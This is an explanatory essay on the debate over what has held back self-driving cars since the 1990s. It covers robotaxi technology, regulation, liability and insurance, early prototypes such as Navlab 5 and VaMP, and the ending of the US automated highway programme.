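# Social, legal and technical obstacles to self-driving cars: the debate since the 1990s

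## What a car needs before it can drive itself in public

In a self-driving car, an automated driving system made up of sensors, software and controls does all the driving within its permitted conditions, with no human ready to take over. Research groups tried early versions on public roads in the late 1980s and 1990s, with a person at the wheel. By 2026 companies in the United States and China were running robotaxis, self-driving cars that carry paying passengers. Waymo, the largest American operator and a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 3,000 vehicles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, according to its paper *Advice, not control* (2026).

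Since the 1990s, engineers, lawyers and executives have disagreed about what keeps self-driving cars off the road. Some have held that perception and control were the more manageable problems, and that liability, regulation and public acceptance would determine when the cars arrived. Others reply that the cars did not drive well enough and that people had good reason to refuse them. Judging between these views requires a rough understanding of what the car does and what other people must provide before it can drive in public.

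### How the car drives

Before its cars carry anyone in a new area, Waymo maps the area in detail, down to lane markers, kerbs and stop signs. The software then locates the car by matching live sensor readings to the map, because satellite positioning can drop out. Lidar supplies some of those readings by firing laser pulses in all directions and timing the reflections. A pulse that returns after 200 billionths of a second has hit something 30 metres away, and millions of pulses make a three-dimensional picture. The 29 cameras on Waymo's Jaguars pick out traffic lights and roadworks. Radar measures distance and speed and works in rain, fog and snow. Waymo (2026) explains in an account of its newest hardware that the sensors overlap so that lidar and radar can compensate when a camera's view is limited.

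The software then predicts several paths that each nearby car, cyclist or pedestrian might take, and plans the car's own path, speed and lane. The last step, control, turns the plan into commands to the steering, brakes and motor. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which large learned models do most of this work. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead, where the car should turn round even though its lane is clear. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car. Separate onboard software then checks those paths.

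A driverless car also has to cope with its own breakdowns. Waymo's cars have a second computer constantly running in the background, and duplicate steering, braking and power, so that they can still stop if the main system fails. Engineers call the resulting state a "minimal risk condition". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives two occasions for it, which are a malfunction and a car being about to leave the conditions it was designed for. Some risk remains, because a car that halts in a live lane is a hazard to everyone behind it. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) lists stopping in the middle of the road among the robotaxis' known oddities.

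### Levels, operating conditions and the people out of sight

The industry grades automation from 0 to 5, using a scale from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE, an engineering standards body. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise at all times. At Level 3 the driver must take over when the system asks. At Level 4 the car needs no driver within set conditions. Level 5 would remove those conditions, but nobody has deployed it. Carmakers have sold Level 2 systems since the mid-2010s and Level 3 systems, in a few models, since 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). Level 4 is available mainly through robotaxi services in selected cities.

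The "set conditions" are the roads, weather, speeds and times for which developers design a system. Engineers call these operating conditions the "operational design domain".

An SAE level describes how driving tasks are divided between the driver and the automated system, not how well either performs them. In SAE's own example, a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a lay guide to the SAE standard, treats a developer's stated level and operating conditions as "a promise to the public". A shuttle that circles one business park on dry afternoons and a car that crosses Manhattan in sleet can both be Level 4, so a claim that the technology is ready means very little without stated operating conditions.

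During testing, companies usually put an employee called a safety driver in the car to watch the system and intervene if needed. A test vehicle becomes a self-driving car once the company removes that person, though remote assistance staff still advise it when it is stuck or its software is uncertain. Waymo had about 70 of these staff on duty at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 vehicles in its fleet. The company says that they answer requests from the car but never drive it, and that the software can reject their advice. Nobody can drive 43 cars at once, so the ratio is some evidence for Waymo's account, but it doesn't show how often the cars need help.

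For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey put that question to seven American companies, and all refused to answer. Tesla disclosed that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Several companies said their cars will typically pull over if the connection fails or lags. The report also cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant, so a car's ability to reject bad advice is an imperfect safeguard. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman also objects to the vocabulary. He points out that a car can be "in charge" of the driving while a human performs part of it, and that if the helpers are drivers, someone has to license them and be accountable for them.

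### Permission, liability, insurance and tolerance

Even a car that drives perfectly needs legal permission to operate in public, someone who is legally responsible for any harm it causes, an insurer to price that risk, and riders and neighbours who tolerate it.

Governments admit new cars to the market in two main ways. Under type approval, used in Europe, an authority verifies that a model meets the standards before its maker may sell it. Under self-certification, used in the United States, the maker declares that the car complies and needs no approval, as ETSC's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* explains. The American regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tests vehicles for compliance, investigates defects and can require recalls. NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2016) argues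 that self-certification is cheaper than type approval and brings new technology to market faster.

That system only partly suits self-driving cars, because regulators wrote most of the standards for a car with a driver. A robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can comply with nobody in the driver's seat, and most Level 4 vehicles keep these controls. A maker that leaves them out must ask NHTSA for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service counted one such exemption for an automated vehicle. No federal standard sets how well the automated driving system itself must drive. Where no agreed test exists, a developer can offer a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

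Many older laws were also written for cars with a human driver. The National Academies' *A Look at the Legal Environment for Driverless Vehicles* (2016) cited international conventions that require every moving vehicle to have a driver, and state laws that require a licensed driver.

In the United States, the federal government traditionally sets vehicle standards, states license drivers and cities manage streets. States also write traffic law and regulate insurance and liability, according to NHTSA's *Automated Vehicles*. Lawyers use the term preemption when a higher level of government overrides a lower one's rules. Federal law bars a state from setting its own vehicle safety standard where a federal standard covers the same aspect of performance, unless the two are identical. Self-driving cars blur this division of responsibilities because the vehicle is also the driver. A rule on how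 the car must behave near a fire engine could count as a vehicle standard, a traffic law or a condition of its licence. Congress has not settled the matter. By February 2026, 43 states had passed some law on automated vehicles, and Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* describes cities such as Minneapolis and Portland trying to write their own ordinances.

A claim over a crash can rest on negligence or product liability. Negligence is legal fault for failing to take reasonable care, as when a driver reads a text message and hits a cyclist. Product liability is a maker's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defect in its product, such as a badly designed brake that fails. Most claims over ordinary crashes are based on negligence, because there is a driver to blame. Without a driver, claims shift towards the companies that build and run the car, and a few firms bear losses that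 were once spread across millions of motorists and their insurers. Lawyers have argued since the early 1990s over whether existing legal doctrine can handle this shift.

Insurers base premiums mainly on expected loss, which is how often claims occur multiplied by what each one costs. They have decades of records for human drivers but little public data on robotaxis. According to ABC News, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, told reporters in 2026 that most companies do not report how many miles their cars drive, which makes a crash rate impossible to calculate. An operator can share its records with its own insurer, so the lack of public data probably hampers regulators and rivals more than the operator.

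People who distrust self-driving cars can refuse to ride in them, but they need political action to keep them off their streets. Surveys by the market research firm J.D. Power found that confidence in highly automated vehicles fell from 2022 to 2023 and recovered slightly in 2024. The National Academies thought that consumers' doubts partly reflected uncertainty about their legal position. Some opposition has little to do with safety. In Washington, D.C., a Teamsters leader has opposed a robotaxi bill partly because of the threat to professional drivers' livelihoods, an objection that would grow stronger if the cars drove perfectly.

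### Three versions of the claim

The idea that society, and not engineering, holds self-driving cars back comes in two versions, and critics answer with a third:

- (a) The technology is ready, and only law and opinion stand in the way.
- (b) Society demands a level of performance that makes the technical problem harder.
- (c) The technology is the limit, and the social obstacles follow from its failures.

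Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had given free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025 in cars with no steering wheel. It got federal approval to charge for rides only on July 30, 2026, and it still needed state and local consent. It was disputed whether these rules were holding back a finished product, because the pressure group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety complained that Zoox had supplied no data to show that the cars were safe.

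Social demands can become engineering requirements. A bill in New Jersey, for example, would require cameras plus at least two additional sensors, so Tesla would have to redesign its camera-only robotaxis or keep them out of the state. Demands for greater safety also add engineering work, because the developer has to prove the improvement as well as make it. By a standard statistical rule, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a type of crash happens less than once in N miles takes about 3N miles without one. Showing a rate ten times lower therefore takes ten times as many miles without such a crash.

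The evidence for the view that technology is the limit comes from cars already on the road. Waymo's vehicles, by then in 15 American cities, were still meeting situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). NHTSA responded with investigations and recalls when robotaxis passed school buses and got in the way of emergency crews, so on this view the regulation is a result of how the cars drove.

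All three accounts rest on real obstacles, so listing obstacles will not show which account is right. We need to identify the binding constraint, the obstacle whose removal would speed deployment even if the others remained. The term comes from economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) argued that governments of poor countries waste effort on long lists of reforms, because a problem can be large without being what holds growth back. For example, abolishing a heavy tax on foreign borrowing will do almost nothing for growth if nobody in the country wants to invest. Likewise, repealing a law that bars self-driving cars from certain streets will do little to speed deployment if the cars cannot handle those streets.

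In their model, easing one distortion has a direct benefit, which is zero if that constraint does not bind, and an indirect effect through all the other distortions, which can be negative. Similarly, a state that admits self-driving cars too early may have a crash that harms public trust more than the permission helped. The Growth Lab, the Harvard group that applies the method, adds that a binding constraint can be recognized in practice because it is usually scarce and therefore expensive. If permission is the binding constraint, finished cars should stand idle while companies spend heavily on lobbying or move to friendlier states, whereas if technology is the constraint, permits should go unused.

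Places with permissive laws therefore offer the best test of which obstacle is holding driverless cars back. If law and opinion are the only obstacles, driverless services should start there quickly and grow until they meet demand, and loosening the law elsewhere should sharply increase the number of cars without any change in their software. If the public expects driverless cars to be safer than ordinary drivers, legal permission will not be enough. Companies will hold back cars that already drive as well as an ordinary motorist, or withdraw them after a crash that would have gone unnoticed with a human driver, and the pace will vary with the risk that local people accept. If the technology is the limit, services in permissive places will stay small, keep to easy streets and fair weather, or retain their safety drivers. Restrictions will mostly follow failures, and companies will be able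 to satisfy existing rules by improving their systems.

Texas has long been one of the more permissive states for self-driving cars, and Tesla launched its robotaxi service there in mid-2025. About a year later, Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) criticized the service. The long waits may only mean that Tesla chose to run few cars, but that choice is less likely to explain the stalled rides. State law cannot explain why Tesla trails Waymo, the industry leader, because Waymo carries passengers in Austin under the same law.

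Companies choose where to operate, which weakens the test. Phoenix, an early favourite, combined friendly rules with wide roads and almost no snow, so either its laws or its easy driving conditions could explain success there. Cases in which only one thing changes are better evidence, such as when a legislature rewrites its rules while the cars stay the same, or when two companies apply to the same regulator and only one is approved. The obstacle may also differ from place to place. Hausmann and colleagues based their method on the observation that binding constraints vary by setting, and snow may stop a robotaxi company in one city while a union stops it in another.

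## The first road-going prototypes, 1986 to 1997

Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and the Bundeswehr University in Munich built the best-known early cars that used cameras to follow public roads. Both universities kept a person at the wheel, so their results show what was holding self-driving cars back mainly through the tasks that person still had to do.

### Navlab and the drive to San Diego

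Carnegie Mellon's first Navlab, in 1986, was a computer-filled Chevrolet van with a top speed of about 20 miles an hour. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, then a doctoral student there, gave it a neural network called ALVINN, a program that learned to steer from examples. Its main input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, and its output was one of 45 steering directions. Pomerleau reported in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that it could learn a new situation in under five minutes from a human driver's steering. Because a competent driver never strays far from the lane, the network got no examples of how to recover. To create them, Pomerleau shifted each image sideways by several amounts and adjusted the steering to match, which turned every example into eleven.

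Early in 1995 Pomerleau dropped ALVINN for a new program, RALPH, that did not need this training. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler* divides its work into three steps:

1. The program resampled the camera image into a view from overhead, so that the edges of a straight road ran parallel and no longer converged in the distance.
2. It tried out possible curves and chose the one that best followed the visible features of the road. These could be lane markings, but also pavement joints, oil stains or ruts in snow.
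3. It added up the brightness of each column of pixels to get a single row of numbers, and compared that row with a template for a car in the centre of its lane. As Pomerleau, in *System and method for estimating lateral position*, explains, the sideways shift that gave the best match was the car's distance from the centre.

The curve and the distance together gave a steering command, which went to an electric motor on the steering wheel.

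In July 1995 Pomerleau, by then a research scientist at the university, and Todd Jochem, a doctoral student, took RALPH across the United States in Navlab 5, a 1990 Pontiac minivan that a parts maker had saved from being scrapped. According to *Back to the Future* (Crowe and Jochem, 2015), the equipment cost under $20,000. It consisted of one 486-class computer, a colour camera, a gyroscope and a satellite receiver used only to measure speed. Over seven days RALPH steered for 2,797 of 2,849 miles, or 98.2 per cent. Jochem's account does not give the number of interruptions or the longest stretch without one.

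The researchers handled the van's throttle and brake, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*, so a person decided how closely to follow a lorry and when to stop. RALPH located the road but did not detect the cars on it. Because it only steered, it does not reach even Level 2 on today's scale. Pomerleau and Jochem (1996), in *Rapidly Adapting Machine Vision for Automated Vehicle Steering*, describe it modestly as a system that helps drivers steer.

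The law seems to have caused little trouble. The only approval Jochem mentions is from the university's trustees, and he is not certain they gave it. A licensed driver worked the pedals, so the questions of permission and fault that a driverless car raises hardly came up.

### VaMP on the autobahn

Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich automated speed as well. Its first vehicle, a five-ton van called VaMoRs, reached its top speed of 96 km/h on an empty stretch of new autobahn in 1987. PROMETHEUS, a European research programme led by the car industry, had planned to guide cars with buried cables. Dickmanns (2024), in *Evolution of the “4-D Approach” to Dynamic Vision for Vehicles*, recalls that the programme adopted computer vision after the VaMoRs run. Daimler-Benz later asked for the system in a passenger car, and the group fitted it to a Mercedes saloon, VaMP.

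Computers of the time were too slow to analyse every pixel of a video stream, so Dickmanns's method relied on prediction. The software kept an estimate of the position and speed of each nearby vehicle. Suppose a car is 50 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 5 metres a second. One twenty-fifth of a second later, when the next image arrives, the car should be 49.8 metres away. The software worked out where the car's edges should appear in that image and searched only near there. It then used any error in the prediction to correct its estimates before the next image. Engineers call this kind of estimator a Kalman filter. Dickmanns wrote in *Vehicles Capable of Dynamic Vision* that the method reduced image processing by a factor of 10 to 100. He called the method the "4-D approach" because it treated time as a fourth dimension.

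The computer used the same estimates to control the car. To stay in lane, it steered in proportion to how far the car was from its intended position. To change lanes, it ran a stored sequence of steering movements, scaled to the car's speed, and corrected any drift along the way.

PROMETHEUS held its final demonstration near Paris in October 1994. VaMP and its Daimler-Benz twin drove in ordinary three-lane traffic at up to 130 km/h with guests on board, tracking as many as ten other vehicles. Both cars also determined when it was safe to overtake, but a safety driver had to approve each lane change.

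In November 1995 VaMP drove about 1,600 km between Munich and Odense in Denmark, with steering and speed under automatic control for about 95 per cent of the distance. It made more than 400 lane changes by itself, according to *T.2 Autonomous Ground Vehicles; external sites*, a page on the project's website. The longest uninterrupted stretch was about 160 km. According to the group's publications, the mean distance between resets was about 9 km, and the system managed more than half of the resets without human help.

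VaMP reached 180 km/h on an empty stretch in northern Germany, where the safety driver had to watch for distant obstacles. Its cameras could follow traffic only to about 100 metres, a distance the car covered in two seconds at that speed. Stopping would have taken more than 150 metres, even with hard braking. VaMP's 95 per cent was a more impressive result than Navlab 5's 98.2 per cent, because VaMP's computer was doing much more of the driving.

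The University of Parma made a similar long-distance drive with cheaper equipment in June 1998. Its car, ARGO, had two low-cost black-and-white cameras and one ordinary Pentium computer. The software found the painted lane markings, and a small motor on the steering column turned the wheel. The ARGO Project reported that the car covered about 2,000 km round Italy in six days, 94 per cent of it automatically, with a longest automatic stretch of 54 km. Alberto Broggi, who led the work, told Times Higher Education that people took over only on ramps and at toll booths (*Professor reads newspaper in ton-up robocar on autostrada*). *ARGO and the MilleMiglia in Automatico Tour* (Broggi, Bertozzi and Fascioli, 1999) describes automatic steering, so the 94 per cent is more comparable to Navlab 5's figure than to VaMP's.

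### San Diego, August 1997

The American government was meanwhile paying for research on roads as well as cars. In August 1997 the National Automated Highway System Consortium, a partnership of companies, universities and public agencies, demonstrated its work on 7.5 miles of Interstate 15 in San Diego. More than 20 automated vehicles ran for four days on two carpool lanes that the organisers had closed to other traffic, according to *The Dream of an Automated Highway* (2007), an article in the Federal Highway Administration's magazine *Public Roads*.

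The University of California at Berkeley led the demonstration of platoons, which are strings of cars travelling close together under computer control. *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration* (Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau, 1997) describes how it worked. Workers had set magnets into the road every 1.4 metres. Sensors under each car's bumpers measured how far to one side each magnet lay, and the computer steered to follow the line. The engineers could also place some magnets north pole up and others south pole up, forming a binary code to signal a coming curve. Each car measured the gap ahead by radar, and 50 times a second it received a radio update on what the lead car was doing.

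Eight Buicks drove this way, 6.5 metres apart, from a standstill to motorway speed and back. At 100 km/h, a car covers that gap in less than a quarter of a second, too little time for a human to react, so the design locked drivers out of the controls. A driver who wanted to take over had to request it and wait until the car had left the platoon and the automated lane.

Driving so close together limits the speed at which two cars can collide when the one in front brakes harder. If it brakes harder than the one behind by *a* metres per second squared, and the gap is *d* metres, they collide with a speed difference of √(2*ad*). With *a* at 5, a gap of 30 metres gives an impact at about 62 km/h and a gap of 1 metre gives one at about 11 km/h. The 6.5-metre gap used in San Diego gives 29 km/h, so the demonstration had only part of the benefit that designers expected from gaps of about a metre.

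Carnegie Mellon's "free agents" needed no special equipment in the road. The two automated cars and two automated city buses used RALPH to steer, radar to measure the gap ahead, and other sensors at the sides and rear. The cars' existing cruise control worked the throttle. In a typical run, the driver pressed a button at 50 miles an hour and let go of the wheel. A minivan with a human driver came up from behind at 65. The automated car detected it with a laser scanner, checked that the next lane was clear and moved over. Later it steered round an orange construction barrel and sent the barrel's position by radio to the vehicles behind, which changed lanes before their own sensors had found it. The run ended when the car stopped for obstacles blocking its lane.

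This was the part of the event that came closest to ordinary driving, and accounts of it often mention "mixed" traffic. The manually driven traffic was the team's own minivan, whose driver followed a script. The team also simulated the traffic that stopped the car from swerving at the end, and arranged the run so that planned lane changes would be easy. Each car had a safety driver, who could overpower the deliberately weak steering motor. A separate circuit could cut power to all the automatic controls.

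The consortium had called the event a proof of technical feasibility, so none of this was deceptive. The event showed that the sensors, radios and controls could work together at speed with members of the public on board, but it gave little information about how the cars would cope with drivers who were not part of the demonstration.

### What 98.2 per cent leaves out

On the 1995 American drive, a person steered for the remaining 52 miles, or about seven miles a day. How rarely people crash is a useful benchmark for how near that was to a finished product. Americans drove roughly 2.4 trillion miles in 1995, and the police recorded about 6.7 million crashes, or one for every 360,000 miles or so. With about 40,000 deaths a year, the figure Thorpe and colleagues used, there was one death for about every 60 million miles.

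The team may well have steered some of those 52 miles by hand because they were in towns or on exit ramps, rather than to avoid a crash. But if even one moment in the trip would have ended in a crash without a driver taking the wheel, that would be one crash in 2,849 miles, more than 120 times the human rate. A system can steer correctly for 98 or even 99.9 per cent of the distance and still be far more dangerous than an ordinary motorist, because the percentage measures how much of the road it handles easily, and the danger lies in the rest.

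Even if the car had driven all 2,849 miles itself without a crash, the trip would not have shown that it was as safe as a human driver. By the 3N rule from the previous section, such a trip would rule out only crash rates worse than about one in 950 miles. Showing that the car matched the human crash rate would take more than a million miles, or nearly 380 such trips in a row, without a crash or human steering. The automated vehicles at San Diego covered 4,468 miles during the demonstration, which was also far too little to show this, even if none of them crashed.

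Long use also reveals faults that do not appear in a week of driving. Thorpe and colleagues describe a Nevada test track where four driverless lorries had covered more than 800,000 km, circling a 2.9 km oval to wear out samples of asphalt. The lorries followed a buried cable, and their designers had duplicated the sensors, cables and motor windings. The lorries wobbled on every lap at one spot where the cable lay slightly out of line, until they had worn grooves in the road and become hard to control. Their weight also gradually shifted the cable along its conduit until it snapped. The system did its job well, but these faults arose even on a closed loop with no other traffic, pedestrians or junctions.

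### What the builders thought was left

Dickmanns openly described VaMP's failures. At roadworks, German crews paint temporary yellow lines over the white ones, and software working from black-and-white images could not handle the combination. VaMP also had trouble with cars that cut in close ahead, because they entered the cameras' narrow view too late and the software took too long to determine their distance. He expected colour cameras, a wider view and stereo vision to help with both problems. He considered city traffic "not yet amenable" to automatic driving because the scenes were too complex for the computers available.

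*Mixed Traffic and Automated Highways* (Thorpe, 1997), from Carnegie Mellon, treated it as still an open technical question whether automated cars could safely share ordinary motorways or would need their own lanes. The group had so far used simulation to study how a car should choose its lane in real traffic, with other drivers around it and exits approaching. Pomerleau later told Carnegie Mellon University that in 1995 the team thought fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away.

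Systems that helped human drivers did reach the market early. By 1997 a small company was selling RALPH, and Carnegie Mellon was adapting the same camera method to warn drivers who drifted off the road. *Run-Off-Road Collision Avoidance Using IVHS Countermeasures* (1996), a report by its Robotics Institute to the federal safety regulator, describes a design with a light that turns red when the system cannot work, for example in a car park with no lanes. The light is enough for a warning device because the driver is still driving, but a self-driving car that loses the lane has nobody to hand over to and must bring itself to a safe stop.

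Immediately after the San Diego demonstration, researchers and officials from several countries met nearby to discuss what should come next. The notes, published as Bishop (1997) in *First International Workshop on Vehicle-Highway Automation*, record an early form of an argument that continued for the next three decades. Min-Hong Han of South Korea showed a video of a car travelling at 100 km/h on a busy motorway with both front seats empty. A speaker tentatively identified in the notes as Han then called the forecast dates meaningless, because the technology already existed and the pace depended on manufacturers and consumers. Ashok Ramaswamy, of the parts maker Delco, listed cost and product liability among the obstacles.

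Steven Shladover, a leading researcher in Berkeley's programme, answered that software was a harder problem than hardware. He warned the meeting not to underestimate the difficulty of detecting pedestrians before 2005. Max Donath of Minnesota thought "hands-off feet-off" driving was a long way off.

Shladover and Donath had the stronger argument about cars meant to go anywhere. Excusing manufacturers from all liability would not have enabled VaMP to drive through roadworks, and nobody had shown that any of these prototypes could drive safely through a city. Han's video shows that someone was willing to send a car out with nobody in the front seats, but one filmed run, like the longer drives, cannot establish how often such a car would crash.

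The answer is less clear for the platoons, because their designers had removed much of the perception problem. Magnets replaced cameras, and the designers planned to keep obstacles out with barriers and inspections of vehicle loads, so that the cars would not have to detect them. Thorpe and colleagues thought that dedicated lanes were in some ways the easier engineering problem but "a larger societal challenge". Building a new lane in a crowded city could cost as much as $100 million a mile.

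## Why the American automated highway programme ended, 1991 to 1998

The San Diego demonstration of August 1997, in which cars drove themselves in front of the public, was a milestone in a programme that had years left to run. Four months later, the Department of Transportation told the consortium that it would stop paying for the work. The government had also paid for studies of what might go wrong, and their findings make it harder to conclude that society turned down a technology that worked.

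### What Congress asked for

In the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991, Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to develop "an automated highway and vehicle prototype". It wanted the first fully automated road or test track in operation by 1997, with equipment that would fit both new and existing cars. General Motors had already exhibited driverless cars at the 1939 World's Fair, and in the late 1970s it used federal money to look for a design for an automated highway that could open before the end of the century. That funding stopped in 1980, according to the Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), a report by a committee of outside experts.

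Besides the demonstration the law required, the department planned to choose one preferred design for an automated highway and to test a prototype by 2002. NHTSA continued separate research on warnings and emergency braking for human drivers.

The main attraction of an automated highway was extra capacity. Traffic was growing much faster than the road network, and new roads in cities were expensive and unpopular. In the consortium's computer models, a lane reserved for platoons carried between 2,300 and 11,000 cars an hour, depending mostly on the size of the platoons, compared with an assumed 2,200 for an ordinary lane. The models left out lorries and intermediate exits. Automated cars added little capacity when they shared a lane with ordinary drivers, so the benefit depended on closing a lane to everyone else. Many of the social objections to the programme were to that reserved lane.

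The department first paid 15 teams $14.1 million for a year of preliminary studies, which they finished in late 1994. It then sought a consortium to do the development. Two applied, and the department chose the one led by General Motors, largely because it had prominent members from so many of the industries involved. Its nine core members included the builder Bechtel, California's transportation department, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. Work began in October 1994 with a budget of $202 million over seven years, of which the government would pay up to 80 per cent. The department told the consortium to make its main decisions by consensus and to build public support for automated highways as well as study them.

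### The obstacles outside engineering

By February 1996 the Federal Highway Administration had reported, in its *Summary and Assessment of Findings* (1996), that many people expected societal and institutional concerns to be "more difficult to resolve than technical issues" and to have more influence on whether automated highways succeeded. The report condensed the preliminary studies. One of those studies, *Legal, Institutional and Societal Issues Related to the Deployment and Operation* (1995), which the contractor SAIC wrote for the agency, predicted that automated highways would probably meet more societal and institutional obstacles than any other use of computers in road transport. The article *Legal Implications of Automated Highway Systems* similarly described much of the technological basis as "in place" but the legal framework as hardly researched.

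These were opinions, and the 1996 summary did not report how many people held them. The summary concluded that the studies had found no "show stoppers" of any kind. Other researchers, including Hall and Tsao (1994) in *AHS Deployment*, treated the uncertainties as both technical and institutional and gave neither priority.

Carmakers and road owners both worried about liability. With nobody in the car driving, an injured passenger would seek compensation from the carmaker or the state that ran the lane. If the lane's equipment failed, its owner or operator might have to pay. The Federal Highway Administration's 1996 summary listed several possible defendants if a car failed: the company that assembled it, the supplier of the faulty part, the owner who should have maintained it, and the government that set the safety rules. GAO's *Surface Transportation* (1997), a letter to a House subcommittee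 from Congress's audit office, warned that carmakers and state highway departments might hold back unless their liability was limited.

SAIC's lawyers and engineers rated liability a moderate risk. They expected companies to reduce its cost through careful design and pass the rest on to customers through higher prices, as carmakers already did. In the Federal Highway Administration's 1995 study, they wrote that liability could stop the programme only if nobody could contain the total cost or if safety was "less than a sure thing". The size of the legal obstacle therefore depended partly on how safe engineers could make the system.

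The consortium and two transport associations held a two-day workshop on liability in Washington, recorded in the National Automated Highway System Consortium's *Joint Workshop on Liability Issues in Advanced Vehicle Control* (1997). Cheon wrote in *An Overview of Automated Highway Systems (AHS)* (2003) that the consortium's interest groups never agreed even on what the liability issues were, and that each wanted the benefits while someone else carried the risk. Cheon also suspected that a state trying to minimize its own liability would run the lanes so cautiously that they lost some of their capacity.

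Paying for the lanes was a more immediate problem. The consortium estimated that a dedicated lane would cost about as much to build as a carpool lane, and it would need its own entrances and exits. States were already struggling to maintain the roads they had. SAIC thought that private investors would contribute only if an automated lane clearly outperformed the conventional alternatives, and that the public would otherwise pay the whole cost. Most highway departments also lacked the skills to run the lanes. They would have to maintain roadside electronics and software, and repair potholes quickly because the cars might not detect them.

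Critics complained that this use of public money was unfair, because equipped cars would cost more and all taxpayers would be buying a fast lane for affluent drivers. Some of the preliminary studies proposed starting with buses and carpools, which would have spread the benefit to more people but left fewer private motorists with a reason to buy the equipment.

Environmentalists and planners objected to the extra capacity itself. Faster, emptier motorways might encourage people to live further from work and drive more, and the additional cars would probably exit onto streets that were already full. A study for the consortium estimated that platoons would cut fuel use by up to 25 per cent per vehicle mile, because cars travelling close together meet less air resistance. At that rate, a rise of one third in the miles driven would cancel the saving. Critics were asking about the total effect,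 but the consortium reported no estimate of it.

The last of these obstacles was public trust in platoons. The 1996 summary compared automated highways with air travel, which many people fear even though it is safer than driving. A single pile-up that killed people in several cars could ruin the system's reputation, whatever its overall safety record. If the front of a platoon braked suddenly, the cars behind might bump one another at low speed, and some researchers feared that small differences in angle would push cars behind the third or fourth into the barriers. A lorry that broke through from the next lane could destroy much of a platoon.

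In the consortium's own models, platooned cars collided more often at most traffic levels than automated cars that kept further apart, but fewer of their collisions were at high speed, which left the public with a difficult choice. When both the frequency and speed of collisions were counted, platoons were safest only above about 3,500 cars an hour.

Nobody had good evidence on how people would react to automated highways. SAIC relied on an Orlando trial of TravTek, an in-car guidance system. Its users were enthusiastic and did not mind it influencing their route, but they were still driving themselves, so the trial was little evidence of whether they would sit a few metres behind another car at motorway speed with no control over either.

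### The lane and the cars

Even if the public had accepted all this, the programme had no obvious way to begin. Until the first automated lane opened, commuters would have benefited only from what the equipment could do on ordinary roads, so few would have bought it. The state would then have had to decide whether to provide a lane for a few cars.

Suppose a motorway has three lanes in one direction, each carrying the 2,200 cars an hour that the consortium assumed for human drivers. If one car in twenty has the equipment and the state reserves a lane for them, 330 cars an hour move into it. The other 6,270 must fit into two lanes with room for 4,400. Ordinary drivers are worse off until a third of all cars have the equipment. The state could build a fourth lane instead, but at first it would carry 15 per cent of an ordinary lane's traffic at the full cost of construction. If the state waits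 until there are more equipped cars, commuters still have no reason to buy them.

Researchers proposed two main solutions. One was for government to create the first users by converting its own vehicles and buses, offering incentives to motorists, and equipping at least one lane of a regional motorway so that early buyers got the full benefit. According to Cheon, opponents replied that the public would still be paying for a lane used by a few mostly wealthy people, and they doubted that even wealthy drivers would equip a car for one or two routes.

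The other solution was for carmakers to sell cruise control that kept a safe distance, then collision avoidance, then automatic lane-keeping, until enough cars had most of the parts that an automated lane required. Most of the preliminary studies favoured a planned evolution of this kind. Some of the researchers warned, however, that these products might not sell as well as full automation because they offered less. They also pointed out that equipment for these early steps, which had to work among human drivers, might be more complicated and expensive than equipment for a lane without them.

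Liability also gave manufacturers a reason to avoid the stage that had to come first, which was running automated cars in mixed traffic. Participants in the 1997 workshop thought that this would be easier to introduce than dedicated lanes but would expose companies to more legal risk.

A car that could drive itself in ordinary traffic would have avoided the transition problem, since its first buyer would need neither a special lane nor other buyers. According to the Federal Highway Administration's summary, the programme could not offer such a car because human drivers are unpredictable, and sensors and controls good enough to deal with them were "beyond the current state-of-the-art". In mixed traffic it could offer only what is now called Level 2, with a driver supervising. The transition problem was therefore partly technical as well as economic, because the cars could not yet manage without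 a special lane.

### How the money stopped

Support was weakening well before the demonstration. In September 1996 the consortium held a workshop in Minneapolis to start narrowing down the designs. But the participants were more interested in discussing whether automated highways were worthwhile at all, and more interested in partial automation than in the planned full automation. The department began to rethink the programme at about the same time.

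Department officials gave GAO two main reasons for the change. Almost nobody in the administration, particularly in its budget office, supported research that would take 20 to 30 years to produce benefits. State highway agencies, local planners and environmental groups had also shown little enthusiasm when the consortium consulted them. An official of the state highway departments' association added that most of its members were concerned with near-term maintenance and safety and did not plan that far ahead.

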